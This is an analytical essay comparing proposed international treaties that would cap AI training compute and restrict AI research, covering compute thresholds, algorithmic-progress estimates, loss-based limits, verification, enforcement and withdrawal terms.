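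*A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems, but people could still invent better methods themselves. The rule would apply to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. *A Narrow Path* argues that this leaves most software unaffected. One reader responded that the rule still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

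Under a strict reading of the rule, a researcher could design a new training method on paper but could not ask a chatbot to help write the code. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited technology companies that said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Regulators would therefore have to disrupt a common way of working or allow many exceptions. Another reader expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to help. But even a weak version might be worth having if it stopped AI agents from running research projects by themselves.

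Aguirre would leave most AI research unrestricted. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful general AI, so governments can control it through the hardware. A chip designed to stop after a licensed number of operations would stop regardless of the algorithm it was running. This approach interferes least with scientists, but it depends heavily on nobody finding a way to build such AI with much less computation. The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues likewise regulates development above a computing threshold and leaves smaller experiments unrestricted.

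### An international laboratory above the cap

Some proposals would let one international laboratory build models that are illegal for everyone else to build. The best known is the consortium that Miotti and Wasil propose alongside their cap. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe it as highly secure and focused on safety. Member states would fund it and share the benefits fairly, and companies elsewhere could continue to develop narrow AI. Their abstract does not address political feasibility.

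The 2023 treaty is less clear. Its planned agency would study highly powerful AI and how to control it, and could lift the moratorium only with evidence of safe methods. But the ban has no exception for the agency, so it is unclear how the agency would get that evidence. *A Narrow Path* also proposes an international laboratory, GUARD, which one reader compared to the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

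The MIRI draft does not provide for such a laboratory at the start. Scher and colleagues mention a cautious, globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

The case for an exemption is that researchers need to learn how to control powerful AI, and experiments on weak models may not show how stronger ones behave. A shared laboratory might also make secret national projects less tempting, since every member would benefit from its work.

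A reader of the 2023 treaty objected to letting an international laboratory exceed the cap, arguing that the cap exists because nobody, including the laboratory, knows how to build advanced AI safely. The reader argued that if exceeding the cap is safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects, and if it might not be safe, the laboratory shouldn't do it. The reader also thought a rule without exceptions would be easier to defend in public.

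The objection is convincing if the laboratory is allowed to build anything, but less so if it takes small steps. Training one model at three times the cap and studying it for a year in a guarded building is less risky than letting fifty companies train and sell such models. But the laboratory would need its own limit, or it would eventually take the risk the cap was meant to prevent.

Whoever ran the laboratory would also have a great deal of power. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes moving most advanced computing into a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which would coordinate AI development there. States could still monitor and stop the work, through measures ranging from a collective off-switch to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. This reduces the danger that the organisation takes control, but gives each state more ways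 to disrupt the project over an unrelated quarrel.

### Four projects

The next table shows how four research projects would fare. The existing model in the first row took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| Project | MIRI draft | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how an existing large model works | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing a more efficient optimiser in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP | Restricted, probably prohibited | Allowed | Allowed if people do the work | Allowed |
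| Training a protein model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and listed techniques | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a safety experiment | Banned without a carve-out | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model as it answers a question. They mostly run the model and record its internal signals, which isn't training. They may also train small networks to decode those signals, but these training runs could easily stay below 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would therefore allow most of this work.

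If the researchers accidentally discovered how to train models much more efficiently, they would report it through a secure channel that their government would have to provide. Under the 2023 treaty they couldn't legally possess the model, so the treaty would ban some of the safety research its drafters want.

An optimiser is the rule that decides how much to change each parameter after a mistake. Suppose a new one halves the computation training requires. Optimisers are among the methods the MIRI draft names, and the new rule could help train almost any model, so it would hardly count as application-specific research. A saving of half might not be "dramatic" under Article VIII, but the commentary would cover it. If the division prohibited the work, the inventor couldn't publish it or teach it to students either.

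A model that predicts the shapes of proteins could help chemists design drugs, and the MIRI draft encourages such research. Training one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would still need approval and could use only listed techniques. A team that had designed a network specifically for molecules would have to wait for the technical body to list the design, even though Article VIII does not restrict the research. The body could approve the design for protein models only, which would let the team continue without helping anyone train a better chatbot.

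Suppose researchers want to train two large models, one by ordinary methods and one by a new method meant to make it more honest. The MIRI draft allows carve-outs from its ban for "safety evaluations", which normally means testing a finished model. The technical body could interpret that term broadly, or declare the experiment safe under its general power to grant carve-outs. It would also have to list the new method, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the runs.

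A version that needs less compute would apply the new method to an existing large model. The team could use up to 10²² FLOP without approval, or up to 10²³ with approval and a listed method. This would probably answer many of the team's questions, but it couldn't show whether the method works better when developers use it from the start of training.

An experiment above 10²⁷ FLOP would face the same problem under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

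### Checking what researchers are doing

Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. The technical body could also monitor these people's employment, and the two countries could place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. An earlier version also covered researchers' whereabouts, but the newest one does not.

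Each state would also need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise violations. Scher and colleagues add that governments could offer incentives, because the agreement might leave many experts unemployed. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Their estimates of how many people might matter vary enormously:

| Group | Estimated size |
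|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The second row comes from a count of 2,708 contributors to six companies' models, rounded up generously to account for companies that publish no contributor lists. Interviewing a group of that size is realistic. If each person had two interviews a year and each team could do 500, twenty teams could cover 5,000 people. The 70,000 people at conferences would require 280 teams. Ten million people would require 40,000 teams, so inspectors would have to choose whom to interview.

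Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for doubt. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of past limits on science, the Soviet Union ran the programme in secret for two decades after signing the treaty that banned it, employing tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. That treaty had no inspections, so interviews and auditors should make a secret programme easier to detect, but they would do little against a state that coached its scientists or hid them.

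The drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an unconventional kind of AI, and such a group might never appear on an interview list. The estimates also assume that people do the research. If AI agents did much of it, interviews would reveal less, and inspectors would need to see what the agents were running.

### Scientific freedom

American courts could strike down limits on publishing. In the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a weapon, and the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he needed an arms dealer's registration and an export licence to publish his code abroad. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, as *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts. The review concludes that courts would probably reject a ban on publishing new AI algorithms, though the Supreme Court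 has not decided the question.

Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret as soon as anyone creates it, even outside government. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) studies how a scheme for classifying AI research might fare against lawsuits, including those based on free speech and administrative law. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if governments implement it carefully.

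Nuclear secrets were also easier to protect because, according to the review, they were hard to replace, easy to recognise and of little use without rare materials. AI researchers, by contrast, move between companies and take ideas with them, and nothing obvious marks a useful algorithm as dangerous. The MIRI draft's chip register would partly restore the protection that scarce materials gave, since a stolen algorithm for training large models is less dangerous if the thief can't get enough chips.

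The drafters suggest that governments begin by restricting the funding and publication of research. Funding seems the better place to start, because a government can stop paying for research without forbidding anyone to discuss it. From 2014 to 2017, the United States paused federal funding for gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that could make viruses more transmissible. But a similar pause would not stop AI companies, because they pay for their own research.

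### Vague categories and lost safety research

A researcher can't always know in advance whether a project is restricted. Someone testing a new optimiser may not learn until the experiment ends whether it saves 5 or 50 percent of the computation. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart.

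Under the draft agreement, the Research Controls division would answer questions about which research is allowed, much as an American agency does for nuclear secrets. This would help, especially if the division published its answers and promised not to punish people who followed them.

An AI agreement could also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals into three lists by how much peaceful use they have. *Restricting Dangerous Research* suggests a similar approach for AI. Lists of named methods would be clearer than words such as "significantly", but they would always miss methods that nobody had invented yet.

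Safety researchers also object that a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it more useful, and so might count as restricted. Scher and colleagues reply that a long halt would give safety research time to catch up, and that its record so far is too poor to justify rapid AI development. But Article VIII doesn't list safety research among the work it permits. Adding it to the list, and classing safety work that also increases capabilities as controlled rather than prohibited, would remove much of the uncertainty.

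It would not help researchers who need to study models larger than the cap allows. The drafters accept that loss because they think building such models is itself dangerous.

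## Who can change the limits, and can they keep up with better algorithms?

Limits on research would at best slow the discovery of better training methods, so someone would have to keep lowering the thresholds to hold capabilities steady. The drafts differ on who could do that and how quickly.

### Who may raise or lower a threshold

Under the 2023 treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the ban threshold. The text doesn't set a voting rule for these conferences or specify whether a decision would bind every party at once or need each party to ratify it first. If ratification took two years, the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect.

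The agency that the parties promise to negotiate would eventually take over adjusting both thresholds, and it alone has an express power to lift the ban. A single state can only be stricter, since Article XI lets each government regulate systems below the thresholds or add other tests, such as benchmark scores. A country could therefore impose a lower cap at home without waiting for an international decision.

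In the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, can change a threshold in an emergency. This power is useful mainly for lowering a limit, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that calls for a larger training run. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council agrees to it, and every Council member has a veto, so at first any lasting change, up or down, needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifications so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

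Either country can veto a higher limit, as the drafters presumably intend, but either can also veto a lower one. The old limit then stays in force while algorithms improve, so the agreement gradually loosens without anyone voting for that. Negotiators could instead write in a schedule that lowers the limit by a set fraction each year unless both members vote to hold it. A schedule that turned out too steep would prevent some useful models from being trained, but the Council could correct it.

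Aguirre would let an international agency raise or lower his caps. Until such an agency exists, his plan starts with the US government, which could presumably change its own cap. The first phase of *A Narrow Path* relies on national laws, which legislatures can amend unless a treaty prevents it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a threshold for audits but none for bans. Its safety institutes would judge the models themselves, so an outdated threshold would do less harm, although it would still determine who gets audited. The Pause Button paper doesn't address diplomacy or who would revise its limit.

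### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then gains on older, larger runs as follows, with *t* in years:

Size of the matching run today = 10²⁴ FLOP × 3ᵗ

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ = 10²⁶ when *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

So after 4.2 years, a developer who obeyed the cap could build what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to shrink at the same rate:

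Cap after 4.2 years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴·² ≈ 10²² FLOP

In the MIRI draft, oversight begins at 10²² FLOP. If the ban threshold fell to that level, the ban would cover the whole range in which developers may now train with approval. The oversight threshold would then need to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP, about one day of computing on a single H100, to stay a hundred times below the ban.

By the same rough arithmetic, even if a conference in Geneva agreed on the right cap every year, the cap would be three times too loose by the next meeting. Algorithms ordinarily improve by only about 9 percent in thirty days, so the Director-General's power adds little against steady progress. It is better suited to a sudden jump, such as another invention on the scale of the transformer. If the rate has held since 2023, a run at Miotti's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with that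 year's methods. That is more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a level GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published by Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a curve to more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same standard collections of text, to separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three. The 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, or from a factor of 5.3 a year down to 1.8, so the 4.2 years could be less than three or nearly eight.

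Applying the figure to a future cap takes several more assumptions:

- Progress continues at its historical pace, although the MIRI draft would restrict the research behind it.
- The gains are the same at every size of run.
- Equal skill at predicting text means equal capability, which leaves out most of what post-training adds.

The first assumption probably makes the calculation too pessimistic for the MIRI draft, and the third makes it too optimistic for all the drafts. Newer work examines the second assumption.

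### Newer estimates

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of the two and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or a factor of about 1.9 each year.

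That is slower than the older estimate, but the largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's ban threshold, and many improvements only help in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might save about 10 percent of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters at 10²⁵, so the saving would hardly show up in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

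Some methods only work above 10²⁴ FLOP, so if nobody may train above that limit, progress might be much slower than in the past. Davidson (2026) raises this possibility in *Updates from METR report*, but notes that the evaluation group METR sees no bottleneck ahead in AI research, which counts against it. Davidson also accepts that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. Doubling the speed squares the yearly improvement factor, so a threefold improvement each year becomes ninefold.

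| Yearly fall in the computation needed | When a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run of the starting date | Cap that holds capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (small runs, 2019 to 2025) | 7.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 times (the usual figure) | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 9 times (the usual figure at double speed) | 2.1 years | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |

A cap would last most of a decade if algorithms improved at the slow rate, but only two years at the fast rate. Negotiators who fixed the schedule for changing the cap in advance would have to guess which rate to plan for.

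Patel and Han attribute most of the gain they measured to data rather than models, so a restriction on new algorithms would miss most of it unless the restriction also covered data. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques includes ways of choosing and generating data, but a better collection of text may not involve any new technique.

### One laboratory's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures that AI companies normally keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen. To calculate the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came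 next, then averages the results. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would score 0.69.

METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2 percent a year at the old pace and rises by 17 percent a year at the new one. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary.

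Multiplying the threefold rate by seven would be wrong because the curve shows loss against calendar time. Loss can fall because a company trained with more FLOP or because it used the same FLOP better, and a fixed cap prevents only the use of more FLOP. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and a treaty negotiator needs that version too.

The bend has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and followed it with several larger runs. Anthropic's data fit this quite well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, and METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was nearly flat beforehand while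 Anthropic's was not, as Techkoll reports. On this reading, a good deal of the factor of seven comes from an unusually slow start.

The measurement has its own problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's sample is small and that the company changed how it split text into tokens partway through the series. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. Two broader capability indices, from Epoch AI and METR, show no bend at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores could keep rising steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

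Even so, the episode is evidence against using a fixed FLOP limit. If gw is right, new methods can accumulate unused for two years before a developer combines them in one training run. A cap reviewed once a year would be updated too late, and the historical average rate of improvement would have given no warning. The data don't show how much of the improvement would have been possible under 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could answer this by publishing the FLOP used for each data point, and an agreement could require them to do so.

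### What a lower cap does to the rest of the system

MIRI chose its registration limit of 16 H100s so that an unregistered cluster would need two years to break the ban. If the cap falls threefold a year and negotiators want to keep that margin, the limit has to fall at the same rate. It would be about five H100s after one year, which is less than one ordinary server, and a single chip after two and a half years. When the cap reached 10²² FLOP, the limit would be about a sixth of an H100, roughly equivalent to a gaming computer, which the drafters want to avoid monitoring. If the limit were still 16 H100s at that point, an unregistered cluster could break the ban in a week.

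The higher caps would also have to fall to hold capability constant. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to drop to MIRI's 10²⁴ after about 6.3 years. The cluster speed that *A Narrow Path* prohibits, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would have to drop to about 100 H100s within 4.2 years. Investigators can mostly find a cluster of the larger size, but one of the smaller size fits, with its cooling, in a 12-metre shipping container.

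As the limit falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, well before the monitoring of chip factories. Factories become harder to monitor when simpler chips are eventually good enough for a violation and a small secret plant becomes possible, but such a plant would still be easier to find than the clusters themselves. Monitoring declared chips doesn't get harder, because inspectors check each one individually, though it costs more as the number of owners grows. Tracking new chips also continues to work well.

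Governments can lower the cap with some confidence once they have found nearly all the existing chips. If they have to lower it before then, they will be banning runs on hardware they haven't found. A high cap and a quick search in the early years may therefore protect better than a low cap adopted on the first day, provided that no run under the high cap is itself dangerous, which MIRI would dispute.

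Existing models raise a legal problem because dozens of them are already above 10²⁴ FLOP, and each reduction in the cap would put more of them over it. This matters less in the MIRI draft, where the ban covers only new training. However, the draft's separate limit on post-training would have to fall with the cap. If the cap fell to 10²² FLOP and the post-training limit stayed at 10²³, a company could use ten times as much compute to improve an old large model as to train a new small one.

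The 2023 treaty forbids possession as well as training, with no transition period and no exception for models that were lawful when made. If a company legally trained a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and a conference lowered the threshold to 3 × 10²³ the next year, the company and all its customers would hold a prohibited system from the day the change took effect. If the weights were public, nobody could recall them. Governments of countries with AI companies would have an obvious reason to vote against every reduction. A clause protecting existing models from later changes would make it much easier for a conference to agree on reductions, but it would leave those models in circulation.

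### Is computation still worth capping?

Critics of compute limits can point to a lot of recent progress that had little to do with larger pretraining runs. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

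Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross agreed levels of loss and other measurements until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A loss limit has the advantage that nobody would have to renegotiate it when algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given loss, developers hit the limit with half the FLOP.

But the evidence about reinforcement learning is at least as strong an argument against limiting loss as against limiting computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's position, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to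 put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to use the delay to find better training methods. The MIRI draft at least counts the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, those with the same pretraining loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's capability index, while the best open models gained 13.3. A limit on loss might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if closed laboratories behave like open ones and companies don't respond by working harder on everything else. Ivanov considers the first assumption far from certain.

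Developers could also cheat on a loss limit. Both Ivanov and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) give the example of a model trained never to use the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text terribly but could still be extremely capable. Nobody would sell that model, but subtler versions might escape notice. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing development, and could be part of a better scheme. A more basic problem for an agreement between rivals is that inspectors can measure a model's loss only if somebody shows them the model, whereas they can count chips from outside.

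The better argument for computation is that researchers need it to find efficient methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of software progress:

Progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computation)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI agents multiplied labour by ten and computation stayed the same, progress would speed up about 3.5 times. If computation also grew tenfold, progress would speed up tenfold. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research computation to match, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents in the equation used here are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on that particular equation.

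This supports limits on the total computation a company uses for research more strongly than it supports a cap on single runs, because a company can do many experiments below 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can verify a cap on single runs, which is a sound reason for drafts to rely on one, but critics are right that the capability it allows changes every year as algorithms improve. Both points favour keeping the cap and tying its threshold to a measurement of algorithmic progress.

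The technical body could, for example, train a standard small model each year with the best approved methods, record how many FLOP it needed to reach a fixed loss on secret text, and lower the cap in proportion. At MIRI's prices, a test run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $10,000. If the agreement fixed the formula in advance, a veto could not delay the cut. The test would miss methods that developers kept secret, gains from reinforcement learning, and anything that works only at larger scale, so the Director-General would still need the emergency power for those.

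## What happens when a state breaks the rules, leaves or never joins?

A state may exceed even a well-set cap. Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s in another member state, then learns that someone there has begun a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States' options would depend on which draft was in force.

### After a violation

Under the 2023 treaty, two states in a dispute must settle it through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty sets no penalties of its own, but members must report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. If the accused state is one of those five or a close ally of one, the Council would probably not act.

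Each member would also have to write and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run as it reaches the limit, or for cutting off access to a dangerous model. The plan would help against a company hiding a run from its government, but a government that had ordered the run itself would not use it.

*A Narrow Path* gives national regulators much harsher powers. They could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. These powers apply to companies and individuals rather than states. The international bodies meant to deal with rogue states come only in the plan's second phase.

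In the MIRI draft, the accused state has five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved its ten-day limit because AI moves quickly. Five days is still a long time for a large data centre. With 100,000 H100s at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a state could do this much in the meantime:

100,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 432,000 s ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

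That is 43 times the draft's own ban threshold. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, or there is no time to wait for one, the draft offers stronger responses:

| Response | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or restrictions | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Surrender of AI hardware | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Sanctions | The Council can call for them, and any member can impose its own |
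| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action | Any member with credible evidence; the Council reviews the action afterwards |

Under the consensus rule, which also governs challenge inspections, China can block extra monitoring and the surrender of its chips if it is the accused state, but it has no vote on whether the United States sabotages its data centres. Washington would be left with its own sanctions and then force, without the more moderate responses in the dispute where they matter most.

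### Sabotage and air strikes

The draft's last resort is "Protective Actions", which a member may take when it has credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime.

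The 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run would meet the first condition almost automatically, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption does not cover the undeclared cluster, so Washington would need some evidence of its purpose. The presumption makes enforcement simpler, but it also means, oddly, that a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could count as grounds for an air strike while everyone else went on using DeepSeek-V3 legally. Only the requirement that a strike be "necessary and proportionate" could prevent this.

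Most arms control treaties leave out the use of force. Scher and colleagues included it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written clause can also limit how force is used. The second reason is more persuasive, since states that feel threatened use force anyway. The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

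None of those targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war more harmful than most violations of the agreement. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but a government that has already broken the central ban is unlikely to keep that promise.

The legal basis for using force is also weak. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, but under the draft a member need only appeal to the Security Council before acting. Members might argue that they had consented to this in advance, but that argument would not cover a state that never signed.

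### Leaving, and how quickly a state could use its chips

A state can leave the 2023 treaty by giving six months' notice to the UN Secretary-General and naming the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and it keeps its chips when it leaves.

The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state must, under supervision, send all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making machines to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It could still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

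They want the chips gone because of breakout time, the period between a state's first attempt to build superintelligence and its success. Other states have only that long to intervene. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take, but the time a stock of chips needs for a run of a given size is easy to work out:

| H100s the state holds | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP |
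|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10 million | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

These times again assume half speed in 8-bit arithmetic and that all the chips can work on one job. A state whose chips were spread across dozens of distant data centres would need longer. The table also leaves out the time needed for failed runs and experiments.

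A state leaving the 2023 treaty could prepare its data and code during the six months before its withdrawal took effect, then start training the day its membership ended. A state that had complied with the MIRI agreement until it left would have no large clusters to start with. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding without chips or the industry that makes them might take a decade or more.

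But a government in a hurry to build superintelligence wouldn't give 12 months' notice. It would expel the inspectors and start immediately, and the table would apply. The drafters accept that letting members keep chips may make breakout too quick. They allow it so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely on verification and the threat of force to manage the risk.

They also describe stronger precautions that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Or governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. A shutdown switch would work much faster than sanctions, but it would also be an attractive target for hackers, and either government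 might use it in an unrelated dispute.

One reader of the proposal asked which superpower would agree to such withdrawal terms, and noted that the Soviet Union refused to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control after the Second World War. A member of the drafting team replied that the terms would need a lot of negotiation and that he had little confidence in the specific ones proposed.

A drafting problem would also let the United States or China block the transfer of its own chips if it withdrew. Both sit on the Council that approves where a departing state's chips go, and the text doesn't remove a member's vote when it gives notice, so either could refuse every destination. It would still have the option of destroying the chips, but would be very unlikely to do so.

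### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

The 2023 treaty does little about states that never join. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry. Members could not transfer banned AI systems to outsiders, but no article prohibits selling them chips.

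The MIRI draft would deny non-members chips and chip-making machines, and might later deny them remote access to chips and models. In a post on partial membership, MIRI argues that a coalition could therefore succeed even if some countries stayed out. Few companies can make advanced chips, so if the United States, China and their close allies were members, an outside state would find it virtually impossible to produce competitive ones. The chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete.

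MIRI would add incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and rich members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member states. Without such bans, companies in those states could undercut companies that paid to comply, which would then lobby their governments to leave.

Researchers are harder to contain than chips, and a few dozen leading ones could take much of the relevant knowledge with them if they moved to a non-member state. The draft's ban on helping with prohibited research therefore applies to members' citizens abroad, and MIRI wants researchers to know that moving would not protect them from arrest. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

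The argument is strong for new chips, provided China is a member. It is much weaker for chips that outsiders already own, because a state with 100,000 H100s could use them for several years before they became useless. MIRI recognises this and calls it vital that countries with very large stocks of chips join. "Partial membership" therefore means that nearly all the countries that matter for AI have joined and some of the others have not.

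Taiwan, the home of TSMC, needs a special arrangement because Beijing would oppose its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could accept AI inspectors in the same way.

### Two governments above the rest

Smaller states have good reason to dislike the MIRI draft. The Executive Council can amend the whole agreement by consensus, and amendments take effect immediately for every member. Other members can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. If the United States and China agreed on a change that hurt Brazil, Brazil would have to either accept it or leave the agreement and lose its large clusters.

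The Non-Proliferation Treaty also privileges a few states, but its members can't have new obligations imposed on them in this way. Scher and colleagues expect countries with enough leverage to bargain for a seat on the Council, which helps France or India more than Brazil. Requiring each state to ratify amendments to the articles, while leaving technical numbers to the Council, would address most of the objection without slowing urgent decisions.

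American hawks raise a different objection. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would prevent anyone from enforcing it in China. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty.

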